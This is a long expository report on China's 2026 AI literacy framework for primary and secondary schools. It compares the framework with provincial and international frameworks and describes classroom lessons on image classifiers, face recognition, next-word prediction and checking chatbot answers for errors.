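| Skills | Judging content | Deciding whether output is true, reasonable and suitable |
| Skills | Reflecting and improving | Reviewing the goal, the choice of tool and the quality of the work |
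| Thinking | Computational thinking | Setting out a problem as steps a computer could carry out |
| Thinking | Systems thinking | Seeing direct and indirect, short-term and long-term effects together |
| Thinking | Critical thinking | Weighing strengths against limits, spotting ethical and safety risks |
| Thinking | Innovative thinking | Finding new questions and new solutions |

The four skills are easiest to understand as steps in one piece of work. Suppose a grade 8 class wants to know how much food its canteen throws away. The students decide what to count (the leftovers from each dish, for a week) and which parts of the job a chatbot could help with. They give the chatbot their figures and describe the summary they want. They compare its totals with their own, and perhaps find a column added up wrongly or an unsupported reason why students leave the aubergine. Afterwards they discuss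 whether the chatbot was useful or a spreadsheet would have been quicker.

Only one of the 12 indicators is about how AI works. This seems deliberate, since the ministry told Jiao that it wanted to avoid reducing AI literacy to learning facts and operating tools. Xiong Zhang, a professor at Beihang University in Beijing, defends this choice in *人工智能素养框架发布 第一条为何强调“以人为本”* (张, 2026), an article in Science and Technology Daily. He argues that schools should look for abilities that will serve students for life however the technology changes, or the lessons will turn into a software manual. He has a point, because a child who started grade 1 in September 2026 will finish grade 12 in 2038, and nobody knows which tools she will be using by then.

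Only one of the twelve indicators covers how AI works, but the others also depend on technical knowledge. A student who doesn't know that a chatbot predicts likely text has little reason to doubt a fluent answer, and will probably be worse at judging content. Giving each indicator equal time therefore seems to leave too little for teaching how AI works.

### Humans in the lead

The core idea of the ministry's framework is "human leadership in human-AI collaboration" (*renji xietong zhong de renlei zhudao*). According to Zhang, people lead by choosing the goal, guiding the work as it proceeds, judging the results and answering for the consequences. The first three correspond closely to three of the framework's four skills, while the last belongs mainly to the values area. Under "putting people first", the ministry wrote that humans should make the final decision on "key matters" and take responsibility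 for it, and that AI cannot replace human thinking, judgement and choice.

Leading the work, in the ministry's sense, demands more of a student than approving the result at the end. A student who asks a chatbot for an essay topic, accepts its first outline and hands in the text it writes has approved every step. She has not led the work, because she set no goal of her own and did not judge what the chatbot produced.

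Cai Ke, an education professor at Minzu University of China, told Tang and Liu that banning AI outright for homework may push students to hide their use of it. As he reads the framework, schools should ask how far students may use AI, who decides, and how they keep a record of the process, rather than only whether they may use it.

The ministry has some reason to worry about whether the student or the AI is leading. In 2025 the China Youth and Children Research Center surveyed more than 8,500 students in seven provinces and found that over 60 percent had used AI. An editorial in the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经, 2026), *中小学生AI素养培育要强调人类主导*, adds that over 70 percent, presumably of those who had used AI, used it to help with homework. About half of parents had noticed a change for the worse after their children did homework with AI, most often a weaker ability to solve problems alone. The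 survey didn't test the children, so parents' impressions are weak evidence of harm, but they suggest that the ministry is responding to a concern many families share.

The phrase "key matters" is vague. For an adult it might mean a medical diagnosis or a court verdict, but a nine-year-old makes few decisions of that kind. Teachers will have to find suitable examples, such as whether to trust a stranger online or what should happen in a story the child is writing. It is also unclear how much weight students should give to a program that is usually right. The ministry warns against both fear of technology and blind faith in it, so it evidently doesn't want students to overrule AI just to assert control. They need a lot of practice, as well as a general principle, to learn when to accept its answer.

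### Two indicators from grade 1 to grade 12

The ministry describes primary school as the stage for "sensing and experiencing" AI, junior high for "understanding and applying" it, and senior high for "integrating and innovating". It expects primary students to gain a first understanding of AI and some basic awareness. Junior high students should practise working with AI and learn to use it responsibly. Senior high students should evaluate it systematically on complex tasks and consider its effects from several points of view.

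These summaries contain no examples. Xu (许, 2026), an assistant professor at Nanjing University who studies how public libraries can teach children about AI, offers some in *让人工智能素养随青少年一同“长大”*, a commentary for China Youth Daily. The examples are Xu's interpretation, not the ministry's wording, but they use the same three stages and show roughly how an indicator can change as students get older.

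According to Xu, students should learn to judge AI content in stages. In primary school, they learn what AI can do, and that it is not all-knowing and can make mistakes. Junior high students learn some of the reasons for these mistakes through basic ideas such as data, algorithms and models, and find out that generated content may contain factual errors and bias. They then check and correct information as part of a real task. Xu considers questioning and checking more important at this age than skilful use of the tools. By senior high, students compare different solutions to a problem and assess whether AI was a suitable tool for it.

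"Putting people first" starts with telling a person from a machine. Xu wants primary children to avoid becoming absorbed in AI companions or letting a machine replace observing things themselves, making things and spending time with other people. In junior high, students set the goal of a task, choose the tool and review what happened. In senior high, they decide which parts of a complex job to do themselves, and take responsibility for their judgements and work. They may use AI to widen their ideas or simulate a plan, but should not have it write their work for them.

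The order is sensible, but the timing for judging content looks late. If checking becomes a main aim only in junior high, many students will have used chatbots for years before anyone teaches them to check an answer properly. Younger children could start with easy cases, such as comparing a chatbot's description of their school with the actual building. The ministry would presumably accept this, because it wants students to return to the same ideas in greater depth as they get older, which it calls a spiral.

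### What schools were following in September

Schools had planned the autumn term before the framework came out, so they were using other documents. Those in Jiangsu used the province's curriculum outline, whose four bands cover grades 1 to 3, 4 to 6, 7 to 9 and 10 to 12. The last two bands cover the same grades as the ministry's stages. The emphasis in grades 7 to 9 is also similar, on technology and practice in Jiangsu and on understanding and application in the framework.

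Jiangsu's way of dividing primary school seems better than the ministry's, which treats all six years as a single stage. Children go from learning to read to being nearly teenagers in that time, and a teacher of six-year-olds needs very different advice from a teacher of grade 6. Mu, Xie and Hu also report that digital materials on AI are especially scarce for grades 1 to 4.

Some schools may need to teach ethics earlier. Wang Yuan's plan at Zhongying Middle School, for example, puts ethics in grade 9, after software and hardware. The framework includes values at every stage, and the ministry told Jiao that it had built risk prevention into the whole process. A plan like Wang's could still fit if the software and hardware lessons also cover matters such as privacy, and the grade 9 ethics lessons bring those matters together.

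Mu, Xie and Hu compared Beijing's 2025 outline for its schools with the 2025 guidelines and with outlines from several other places. The first three rows of this table condense their summaries.

| Document | Primary | Junior high | Senior high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 guidelines, on general education | Experience and interest, basic use, safe habits | How the technology works, real problems, engineering thinking | Creative use, systems thinking, technology strategy |
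| Beijing, 2025 | First experience of basic concepts and of AI's effects on study and life | Systematic knowledge, more advanced practice, ethical awareness | Combined and practical work, innovation |
| Guangdong, 2025 | Sensing and experiencing | Understanding and applying | Designing projects, frontier uses |
| 2026 framework | Sensing and experiencing | Understanding and applying | Integrating and innovating |

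Guangdong's phrases for primary and junior high are almost the same as the ministry's. The province's education department also published a literacy framework for students in April 2025, which Mu, Xie and Hu describe as the first from any local education department in China. The ministry may have borrowed from Guangdong, or both may have used phrases already common among Chinese curriculum writers. Either way, the national stages would be mostly familiar to a school that had followed Guangdong's outline.

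Beijing's outline leads students in the same direction as the ministry's framework but is organised by topic. Its four blocks of content are basic concepts, applications and technologies, methods of building AI, and ethics and society. Three of the four are mainly technical. A teacher can turn a block such as "methods of building AI" into a series of lessons more easily than an indicator such as "systems thinking". The framework is more detailed in some areas. It divides practical work with AI into four separate skills and makes sustainable development an aim in its own right, whereas Beijing groups AI literacy into awareness and thinking, application and innovation, and ethics and social responsibility. A Beijing school could keep its topics and use the framework to check what students do with them.

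The four areas predate the ministry's 2026 framework. The 2025 guidelines already combined knowledge, skills, thinking and values, and Anhui province used nearly the same four in its own 2025 outline. The framework lists values first, though both earlier documents listed them last. Zheng Qinhua, a professor at Beijing Normal University, sees this as confirmation that AI literacy is above all about human development. The ministry may have meant that, but the new order doesn't mean teachers will spend more time on values.

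The definition of AI literacy needed some work, because Mu, Xie and Hu's summary of the 2025 guidelines lists AI literacy as one of its own components.

### How it compares with frameworks abroad

An official told Global Times (*China's Ministry of Education releases AI literacy framework*, 2026) that the framework should contribute Chinese approaches to AI education worldwide. Much of the framework would look familiar elsewhere. UNESCO, the UN body for education, science and culture, published a competency framework for students in 2024. Mu, Xie and Hu list its four dimensions as a human-centred mindset, the ethics of AI, AI techniques and applications, and AI system design, each with three levels (understand, apply and create). Xiong sums up China's three stages in very similar terms, as "experience, understand, create". The main difference is that China ties each step to a stage of schooling,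 while UNESCO describes levels of competence.

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the European Commission released a draft framework in May 2025 and the final version on 18 June 2026. According to *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (Rowe, 2026), more than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on the draft. The final version has four domains: engage with AI, create with AI, manage AI and shape AI. It sets out what learners should be able to do at basic, intermediate and advanced levels, and includes classroom scenarios, some of which need no computer.

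None of China's 12 indicators is specifically about designing AI systems, which is one of UNESCO's four dimensions. Chinese students may still build or train something under "basic principles" or "innovative thinking", and Beijing has a content block for this. The OECD and the Commission may have moved closer to China's approach. The fourth domain in their draft was designing AI, but they replaced it with "Shape AI", which includes how human values influence AI systems. A student could presumably do a good part of the new domain without building an AI system.

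Rowe also puts more weight than the Chinese ministry on deciding when not to use AI. In the OECD and Commission framework, refusing to use AI can be a responsible and informed choice, and students learn to set healthy limits and to recognise that AI cannot replace human care or relationships. The Chinese ministry wants students to avoid depending on AI too much and to keep key decisions for themselves, but its answers to Jiao cover thinking and responsibility, not friendship or emotional dependence. Xu partly fills that gap by warning young children about AI companions.

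China's ministry and UNESCO share several values but word them differently. *臺灣中小學教師與學生 AI 素養框架* (2026), Taiwan's own framework, summarises UNESCO's priorities as human rights, inclusion, fairness and sustainable development. China's ministry also names fairness, inclusion and a green, low-carbon approach, and adds that technology should be "safe and controllable". It tells students to respect other people's privacy and dignity, but does not use the term human rights when it explains its framework.

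China's clearest addition is that the ministry wants students to consider how AI affects the country's overall strategy, as well as their own lives and society. This fits the government's other reasons for the lessons and gives students a reason to study AI beyond their own needs. It could also make some discussions harder, because a teacher may be more cautious about debating whether the country's AI strategy has drawbacks than about having a class list the ways a chatbot might mislead a student.

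### A common yardstick, or too abstract to teach from?

The ministry told Jiao that, before the framework, local authorities had unclear goals for AI literacy, no clear requirements for each stage and little to base their teaching on. Zheng Chi (郑翅, 2026), in *培养适应智能时代发展的中小学生*, reports Cai's view that the framework turns literacy from an idea into a public standard that people can describe, divide into stages and assess. Course and textbook writers, teacher trainers and quality monitors can then all refer to the same standard.

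The best argument for setting out what students should know at each age is that they change schools. A junior high teacher in Nanjing may receive children from several primary schools, some with an AI lesson every fortnight and others with a few periods of information technology. Without an agreed idea of what grade 6 students should know, she must start from the beginning or guess what they have learned. Xiong expects the framework to replace disconnected stages with a continuous path, but it can do so only if primary schools teach to it.

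The indicators don't give teachers lesson plans, however. A teacher with a 40-minute lesson can't do much with "innovative thinking" unless someone has turned it into an activity. The ministry's covering notice, on 中国教育新闻网, encourages teachers to design activities around tasks, projects and problems, which leaves the hardest part to them. According to Mu, Xie and Hu, most teachers have neither the time nor the ability to write their own AI materials, and many schools lack textbooks, activity books and teaching guides. *新一代人工智能教育的内涵要义、行动框架与实践进路* (Wang, Huang and Zhong [王, 黄 and 钟], 2026) also lists fragmented courses, outdated content and too much emphasis on knowledge as problems. The indicators might help make courses less fragmented, but teachers would still need materials.

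Teachers abroad have had similar trouble. People who commented on the OECD and Commission draft wanted something flexible and ready for the classroom, so the final version includes scenarios and sample activities. In China, provinces, publishers and universities are responsible for producing such materials. South China Normal University, where Mu, Xie and Hu work, has produced an AI activity book for rural primary schools that had no usable textbook. Guangdong published its student framework with a curriculum outline and a literacy framework for teachers, so its schools at least got the goals and the course content at the same time.

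Public criticism of the framework itself was hard to find in the first week. Guangming Daily, Science and Technology Daily and China Education Daily all quoted Cai and Zheng Qinhua, and two of them also quoted Xiong. All three professors supported the framework. But Cai told Zhang that regions should build a shared collection of realistic tasks with scoring rules, which suggests he doesn't think the indicators are enough by themselves.

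A more precise description, such as "can find three errors in a generated text", would help a teacher plan a lesson, but schools could also very easily drill students on it. The ministry has warned schools not to reduce the framework to a checklist of skills or turn its stages into new exam targets.

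## What happens in a lesson on how AI works?

In lessons on how AI works, younger students often train a small program and find out where it goes wrong. Older students spend more of the lesson on explanation and discussion. The Jiangsu lessons described in most detail cover how a program can learn from examples to sort pictures into categories and to predict the next piece of a text.

### A primary lesson in Nantong

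Liu Dantong teaches information technology at Zilang No. 1 Primary School in Nantong. According to Nantong Net, she began the term's first AI lesson with a program that could already sort pictures of local crafts, and invited students to test it. They put pictures of a dough figure, a piece of homespun cloth and a traditional Nantong kite under a camera, and the program named each one correctly. When they tried blue-printed cloth, an indigo and white cotton fabric for which Nantong is known, the program labelled it a kite.

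The children decided that the AI wasn't clever enough yet. Liu asked how they could get it to recognise the cloth. Some wanted to add a category for the cloth, and others wanted to take more photographs for the AI to learn from. Working in groups, they held up cards showing the crafts and took at least 30 photographs from different angles. They then uploaded the photographs to the program's collection of examples and trained the AI again.

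The natural last step is to test the blue-printed cloth under the camera again. Nantong Net reports the retraining but no second test, so it is unclear whether the children saw their correction work. A class that skips this test has to take the teacher's word that retraining helped.

Liu and her colleagues had adapted a lesson on sorting fruit from Jiangsu's online course materials. Replacing the fruit with crafts was a good idea, partly because children in Nantong know what the cloth is and can catch the mistake themselves. Other schools teach similar lessons. Ziniu News reported before term that Jinling Hexi School in Nanjing planned to teach image classification and simple model training in its middle grades. A grade 8 class at Kelihua Middle School used tablets to program a simulated fruit vending machine, according to Ziniu News in *让每一个孩子被看见、被托举！南京玄武区7万名学生上AI课* (2026).

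### How the program learns

An image classifier uses patterns from earlier examples to sort new pictures into categories that people have set in advance. *Collaborative Machine Learning Model Building with Families Using Co-ML* (2023), a study of a tool that lets families train a classifier together, gives roughly this definition.

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers that record the colour of each dot. During training, the program takes a photograph with a label, such as "kite", and calculates a score for every category. If the score for "kite" is too low, the training procedure slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, so that the score would be higher next time. It repeats this many times with all the photographs. Nobody writes a rule such as "kites have corners" into the program. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the program uses them to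 score new pictures.

Thirty photographs are very few for this. Classroom tools can usually work with so few because they start from a network that has already learned to detect edges, textures and shapes from a huge collection of pictures. The class then trains only the last step, which connects those features to the class's own labels. The Nantong program probably works this way too.

Children often assume that a machine can do things nobody has trained it to do, as *Exploring AI Problem Formulation with Children via Teachable Machines* (2024) found when children designed their own. The blue-printed cloth is a good counterexample because the program could label only the crafts in its examples, and this cloth was not among them.

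### Why the cloth became a kite

A better program would also have made a mistake, because "blue-printed cloth" was not among the possible answers. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) explains that a standard classifier has to put every picture into one of the categories from its training. The program would have labelled a picture of a bicycle as a craft too.

An example with made-up scores shows how this happens. Suppose the program has only three categories (the real one may have had more): dough figure, homespun cloth and kite. It gives the picture of blue-printed cloth scores of 1.0, 1.6 and 2.1, respectively.

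The program then turns the scores into shares that add up to 100 percent, usually with a formula called softmax. In words: raise the number *e*, about 2.718, to the power of each score, then divide each result by the sum of all the results. In symbols, if *zₖ* is the score of category *k* and there are *n* categories, its share *pₖ* is:

pₖ = e^(zₖ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

For the three scores, the powers are about 2.72, 4.95 and 8.17, and their sum is 15.84. The kite's share is 8.17 divided by 15.84, or about 52 percent. It is the largest share, so the screen shows "kite".

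Now the students add a fourth category and retrain the model. Suppose the new category scores 4.0 for the same picture. To keep the arithmetic simple, the other three scores stay the same, although retraining would normally change them a little.

| Category | Made-up score | *e* to the power of the score | Share with three categories | Share with four categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dough figure | 1.0 | 2.72 | 17% | 4% |
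| Homespun cloth | 1.6 | 4.95 | 31% | 7% |
| Kite | 2.1 | 8.17 | 52% | 12% |
| Blue-printed cloth | 4.0 | 54.60 | none | 78% |

The kite's score is still 2.1, but its share has dropped from 52 to 12 percent because the shares must add up to 100. (The last column adds up to 101 because of rounding.)

Softmax depends only on the gaps between the scores. Subtracting 10 from each of the three original scores gives −9.0, −8.4 and −7.9, and the shares are still 17, 31 and 52 percent. A picture that matches every category badly can therefore produce the same shares as one that matches them all fairly well, so the first result does not mean there is a 52 percent chance that the cloth is a kite.

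The children's two suggestions work only together. The program cannot learn a new category without photographs of it, and adding more photographs of kites would still leave no correct answer for the cloth.

A third remedy is to let the program answer "unknown". *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024), a technical paper on this problem, uses a simple rule in which the program gives the top category if its share reaches a set threshold and otherwise answers "unknown". With a threshold of 60 percent, the cloth at 52 percent would have been labelled "unknown", but a blurred photograph of a real kite might be too. The rule can also miss mistakes, because classifiers can place unfamiliar things in a familiar category with great confidence, as *Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition* (2024) points out. If "kite" had scored 5.0 in the made-up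 example, its share would have been about 95 percent, and the threshold would not have caught the mistake.

### Which photographs to take

Photographing the cards from different angles stops the program from depending on one view. *Co-ML* (2023), a study of learners who built classifiers in teams, distinguishes four kinds of variety: the angle, the surroundings, the state of the object (whole or sliced, for example) and the type, meaning different objects of the same kind. One team teaching a program to recognise fruit and vegetables added pictures of the food in people's hands. A member also wanted darker photographs because the classroom was so well lit.

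The Nantong students photographed cards, so 30 pictures may show only a few different pieces of cloth. The program could learn to recognise those cards and still fail with a real tablecloth in a different pattern. To find out, the class would need to test it with pictures it was not trained on. The perfect score at the start of the lesson also proves little if the test cards were the same ones used in training.

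Children can discover this kind of problem for themselves. In *Exploring Machine Teaching with Children* (2021), children trained classifiers to recognise origami, and some of them had their own faces in the photographs. The classifiers stopped working properly when a partner tried them with the same origami, because they had learned partly from the faces. Groups in Nantong could swap programs in a few minutes, and this would probably teach them more about training data than taking another 30 photographs.

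### Face recognition in junior high

At the experimental school attached to Nantong Middle School, Chen Jianan opened the first AI lesson of term by asking why a little robot recognised the teacher but not the students. The class discussed face recognition and the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Yuan Shihan, a grade 7 student, set up the robot to recognise her face. She told Nantong Net that she could now create her own AI as well as use chatbots such as Doubao.

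That may be slightly generous, because in most face recognition systems a company has already trained the network that turns a face into a list of numbers. To register someone, the system stores that person's list. When a face later appears on camera, the system calculates a new list and measures its distance from each stored one. If the nearest is close enough, the system gives that person's name, and otherwise it treats the face as a stranger's. If Chen's robot works like this, the answer to the question is that the teacher's face was on file and the students' faces weren't, and Yuan added a record without training anything.

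Unlike in the cloth example, a face recognition system can treat a face as unknown, but someone has to set the largest distance that counts as a match. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that this limit is 0.8. The teacher's face is at a distance of 0.4 from her stored list and a student's is at 1.1, so the robot greets only the teacher. Raising the limit to 1.2 would make it greet the student by the teacher's name, and lowering it to 0.3 would stop it from recognising the teacher.

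This choice matters in a project at Zhongying Middle School in Nanjing, where grade 8 students are to build an electronic class sign that checks them in by face, Xinhua Daily reported. The sign could mark a student absent because she has new glasses if the limit is too strict, or check in the wrong student if it is too loose.

### Predicting the next word in senior high

A student in Shi Liwei's grade 10 class at Suzhou No. 3 High School said that AI was basically about predicting the greatest probability. Shi had started with everyday examples, including apps that suggest songs. Zou and Su reported that one student was surprised that these counted as AI, and another had never wondered how they worked.

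The remark about probability also fits the cloth example, where the program showed the label with the largest share. Chatbots use the same mathematics on words. During training, a language model receives the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The training procedure compares this prediction with the actual next piece and adjusts the weights, much as it does with the photographs. Nobody has to label the text, though, because it already contains the right answer, which is why companies can train on so much of it.

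A language model might have to continue the sentence "The wind picked up, and the kite rose into the". If only three words could follow, it might score "clouds" at 1.0, "air" at 1.6 and "sky" at 2.1. These are the same made-up scores as before, so softmax again gives shares of 17, 31 and 52 percent. A real model does this for tens of thousands of pieces of text, called tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or, in Chinese, often one or two characters.

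After the program adds "sky", a full stop or "and" is likely to come next, but "clouds" is not. Each prediction depends on the earlier words. If the sentence had begun "The wind dropped, and the kite fell into the", then "river" would be much more likely than "sky". A mechanism called attention lets the model give more weight to the earlier words that are most relevant to the next one, such as "dropped" and "fell".

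The student's conclusion needs one correction, because a chatbot doesn't always use the most probable word. As Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the model produces the probabilities and a separate rule picks a word from them. One rule always picks the most probable word, while another picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, so that "sky" would come up about half the time and "air" almost a third. Developers can adjust the random choice with a setting called temperature. The program divides every score by the temperature before it applies softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities of "sky", "air" and "clouds" become about 68, 25 and 7 percent, which makes the answers more predictable. The random choice is one reason two students can ask the same question and get different replies.

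Liu Zhengyun, a teacher at the senior high school attached to Nantong University, demonstrated another lesson. Liu had given the class's voice assistant several personalities, so the same conversation could turn out differently. These usually come from written instructions that the program adds before the student's question. The model's weights stay the same, but it continues a different text. Liu also wanted students to understand that a system that caters to their tastes shapes what they see of the world. That point is important, but it has more to do with how apps choose content for people than with predicting words.

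### A lesson without sound

Hua Yufeng at the Nanjing School for the Deaf began removing material that depends on sound, such as voice assistants, from the AI course because it is little use to students who can't hear it. Ordinary AI lessons contain quite a lot of such material. For instance, Jinling Hexi School's plan for the middle grades pairs image classification with speech synthesis.

The Nantong craft lesson would need few changes for deaf students, because the pictures go under a camera and the answer appears on a screen. The lesson on predicting words also works in writing. The discussion is harder to adapt. Hearing students can photograph a card while the teacher explains what to watch for, but deaf students who follow sign language have to look at the teacher first and do the task afterwards, so the same lesson may take longer.

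Taking out all the sound would also mean leaving out speech recognition, which turns speech into captions. It is one of the most useful kinds of AI for deaf people, and they have good reason to know how it makes mistakes. A teacher could keep the subject by showing sounds as pictures, with time along one side and pitch along the other, and having students sort them in a classifier lesson much like the one in Nantong.

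Many of these students already know generative AI. On 28 November, Nanjing's audio-visual education centre and Nanjing University of Posts and Telecommunications published a study of 408 students with impaired sight or hearing, from grade 3 to grade 12 at two special schools. Xinhua Daily reported that students with impaired hearing used AI to polish essays, learn English and write programs. The findings are self-reported, from questionnaires and interviews, and don't measure how well the students understand AI. Still, they suggest the school could start with written chatbots that many students have already tried.

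### What a small classifier teaches about chatbots

A child who trains a classifier in a single class hour learns three things that are also true of chatbots: the program's abilities come from examples, it calculates scores, and it can give a definite answer even when it has no good one.

Other parts of the comparison are misleading. When the students in Nantong saw a mistake, they added examples and retrained the program, but correcting a chatbot doesn't retrain it. Lin points out that a language model's weights stay fixed during ordinary use. The correction affects later replies because it is now part of the text that the model continues. Some products also save notes about the user and add them to later conversations, and the company may use the conversation to train a future model.

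The classifier lesson may encourage a common misunderstanding. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) reports that some students, when asked why chatbots make things up, assumed that the model looks for answers in an internal database. A child who has just uploaded example photographs could easily make a similar assumption, that the program compares each new picture with the stored ones. With most image classifiers, a teacher could correct this by deleting the photographs after training and showing that the program still works.

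Chatbots also go through stages that have no equivalent in the craft lesson. After the first training, developers train the model further on sample answers and on people's judgements of which replies are better. They may then connect it to a search engine or other tools. In Lin's example, a language model connected to genetics databases scored 0.83 on a test of questions about genes, while models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. The description "it only predicts the next word" is true of each step inside the model but is a poor guide to what the whole system can do.

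One solution is to have students train a small language model as well. *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (Pope and Tedre, 2026) describes a trial of this with first-year university students in Finland. For homework, the students trained a tiny model in a web browser, and within minutes its output changed from random letters to increasingly coherent text. Before and after the homework, 162 of them explained why language models sometimes produce wrong or strange text. The proportion who blamed the training data rose from 13 to 38 percent. Mentions of mistaken explanations, such as a failed web search, fell from 37 to 10.

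The result is encouraging, but there was no comparison group, and answering the same questions twice may have improved the students' answers. Even afterwards, most students didn't mention training data. They were also much older than the children in Nantong. Pope and Tedre note that tools of this kind are scarce for language models, whereas Google's Teachable Machine has long made it easy to train an image classifier. That probably helps explain why so many school lessons use pictures, although students' everyday experience of AI is with chatbots.

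The lessons also teach little about where a company's training data comes from or who decides what counts as a good answer. Understanding how AI works is only part of AI literacy. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a study of a two-hour workshop for middle school students, concludes that they also need practice in managing their own use of AI.

### How typical these lessons are

Most published accounts describe showcase lessons. Nantong Net covered the first lessons of term and visited a junior high that is one of the ministry's AI education base schools. The rural lesson in Xuyi took place in a lecture hall, with more than 100 student devices connected from other schools. Xinhua's *Beijing launches AI curriculum to empower students* (2025) reports that sixth-graders in Beijing built a program that could converse as Qian Xuesen, the founder of China's space programme. Their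 school is a branch of Beijing National Day School, one of the best known in the city. Ziniu News used the one class with the vending machines to introduce an article about AI education for 70,000 students in Nanjing's Xuanwu district.

These accounts are good evidence that such lessons are possible but weak evidence of what happens in an ordinary week, particularly since the reporters describe no lesson where the software failed or half the class lost interest. The children's remarks also fit the teachers' aims suspiciously well, though reporters in any country choose the best quotes.

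An ordinary class has less equipment and less room for error. A class of 45 might work in groups of five, with one tablet per group. In each group, one child would hold the card and another would take the photographs while the other three watched. After the opening demonstration, all nine groups would have to upload their pictures, retrain the program and test it again before the 40-minute lesson ended. Many teachers would probably run out of time, or train one program at the front while everyone watched. Students could still see the most instructive moment of the Nantong lesson, when the program called a piece of cloth a kite. For that, a teacher needs only one computer, a camera and a picture that fits none of the categories.

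## How are students taught to question what AI tells them?

When the 2026 framework came out, a Ministry of Education official told Jiao that the ministry wants students to test what AI tells them against facts, value standards and what they have already learned, and to correct it where it fails. The official said the aim is to keep students from treating AI output as an "authoritative answer".

The ministry wants students to start questioning AI in primary school. Under the framework, as reported in *教育部：引导小学生使用人工智能时不盲目听从或依赖其结果* (Cover News 封面新闻, 2026), primary students should not blindly follow AI's results or depend on them. Junior high students should weigh its suggestions carefully, and senior high students should be able to analyse its built-in limits and hidden risks.

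The 2025 guidelines already called for junior high students to learn to identify misinformation in AI output, according to Xinhua's *China advances AI curriculum to cover full basic education* (2025). The Australian Department of Education's summary of the guidelines lists this under values. The 2026 framework classes judging content as a skill, which seems more fitting because students need practice to find a false sentence in an answer that looks right, while a teacher can encourage a doubtful attitude in a single lesson.

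### Why a fluent answer can be false

A language model learns to predict the next piece of text, and its initial training rewards it for matching the text, whether or not the text is true. This makes little difference for well-known facts. Many texts name Nanjing as the capital of Jiangsu, so the likely word is also the correct one. The model is more likely to be wrong about facts that few people have written down.

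Suppose a student asks an AI model when a certain village school opened. The model will very likely answer with a year, because sentences about schools often contain a founding year. But if its training text hardly mentioned this school, it has little basis for choosing which year. It might give 1956 a probability of 6 percent, 1958 a probability of 5 percent, and dozens of other years smaller probabilities. A program that always picks the most probable continuation will write "1956". If 6 percent is a fair estimate, that answer has a 94 percent chance of being wrong, but the student sees a confident sentence without the percentage.

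The rest of the answer then has to fit the year. The program may add that the villagers built the school together when their farms became a collective, because texts about 1956 often contain such details. These additions all rest on one bad guess, but most people take detail as a sign of knowledge.

The way developers score their models can make the problem worse. Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued in 2025 that common tests of language models reward guessing. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with a 6 percent chance of being right therefore earns 0.06 points on average, more than "I don't know" does. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average 0.06 − 0.94 = −0.88 points, and guessing would raise the score only when the chance of being right was above one half. Chinese teenagers should find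 this easy to understand, because they also have good reason to guess on a multiple-choice question rather than leave it blank.

A simpler cause of some false answers is that people wrote the false claim first. A rumour that thousands of people have copied can look much like an established fact to a program that learns from text. Connecting a chatbot to a search engine helps with rare facts, but the search may bring back the rumour, or the chatbot may cite a real page that doesn't support its claim. Ross (2026), an American educator, therefore tells students in *How Should Students Fact-Check AI?* that a citation is not proof and that they have to open the link and read the source.

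Even a very accurate chatbot needs checking. If each statement has a 95 percent chance of being true, and the errors are independent of one another, the chance of at least one error in an answer with 20 statements is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Almost two in three answers would contain a mistake, and at 99 percent accuracy nearly one in five still would. These rates are made up, but they show how a student can find a chatbot right nearly every time she checks it and still hand in an essay with an error.

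Some students have heard part of this explanation outside the course. On 26 November He Yanzhe, who helped to draft China's national standard on personal information security, spoke at a school in Xianyang, in the north-west. Zhu (朱, 2026), in *当AI走进学习与生活，青少年如何守住判断力*, reported that he explained that a model guesses the next word, which is why a smooth answer may be false and the same question can get different replies. He also told the students that models don't truly understand knowledge. People who study AI disagree about that, but students can check an answer either way. The talk was part of a public campaign on safe internet use, with the video company Kuaishou as a partner. He Yanzhe's view that a list of risks is not enough, and that students need to know why AI goes wrong, would also suit the course.

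### From a warning to an exercise

Everyone in Liang Qianhui's grade 7 class at Zhuxi Middle School in Yangzhou had already used AI. She ended the lesson by telling them that AI was getting cleverer, but that they should not trust it blindly and should see both its good and bad sides. Zou and Su quote the warning but describe no exercise that went with it.

A warning that AI can be wrong is a reasonable start for children who use chatbots at home without much guidance, but it doesn't help a 12-year-old decide which sentence to doubt. Students who take the warning very seriously may reject good answers, and the others may agree with the teacher but keep using chatbots as they did before.

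Questioning AI can be hard in practice. Mo Ziqing, a sixth-grader in Shenyang, told Xinhua that she does difficult mathematics questions mainly by herself and then uses Doubao to check for mistakes. This is much better than copying the answer, but it is the reverse of what the ministry describes, because the AI checks her work without anyone checking the AI. In mathematics, she can often do that easily by putting the answer back into the original question to see whether it works.

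Lu Yuxiao, the English teacher in the same city whose image generator drew a person called Kitty as a cat, used a mistake that her students could see for themselves because they already knew who Kitty was. They often lack that kind of knowledge when they use a chatbot. Pictures labelled "Kitty" very often show cats, and the request may not have mentioned a girl, so the program probably filled the gap with the most common possibility, much as a chatbot fills in a founding year.

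Cao Wanying, who teaches Chinese at a Shenyang primary school, had her students do more of the checking. They generated pictures of Zhuge Liang, a strategist in the classic novel *The Romance of the Three Kingdoms*. To get a convincing picture, they had to discuss what he looked like, what he wore and the period he lived in. This was a literature lesson, and a June report described both it and Lu's before the autumn course began. The two lessons suggest that checking AI is easiest in a subject the class has just studied, because students who have read the text can spot details that don't match it.

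Shanghai's assessment framework, published in July 2026, includes a similar task for text. *怎样以评价提升学生人工智能素养* (Zhang and Wang [张 and 王], 2026) describes how primary students write publicity for a school reading festival. At the lowest of three levels, students get help from AI with an outline and write the first draft themselves. At the highest, they ask AI to review and improve the text, then check its changes for factual errors and faulty sentences. This is a good exercise because the students wrote the original, so they are the most likely to notice if AI changes a detail such as the day of the festival.

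In Nantong, Liu Zhengyun's lesson with the voice assistant dealt with the "information cocoon", a problem that checking facts won't solve. Liu told Nantong Net that a system that caters to its users puts them in such a cocoon, where they see mostly what suits them. The senior high students compared the assistant's personalities, judged whether its work was creation or imitation, and had it try to identify one student's tastes in books.

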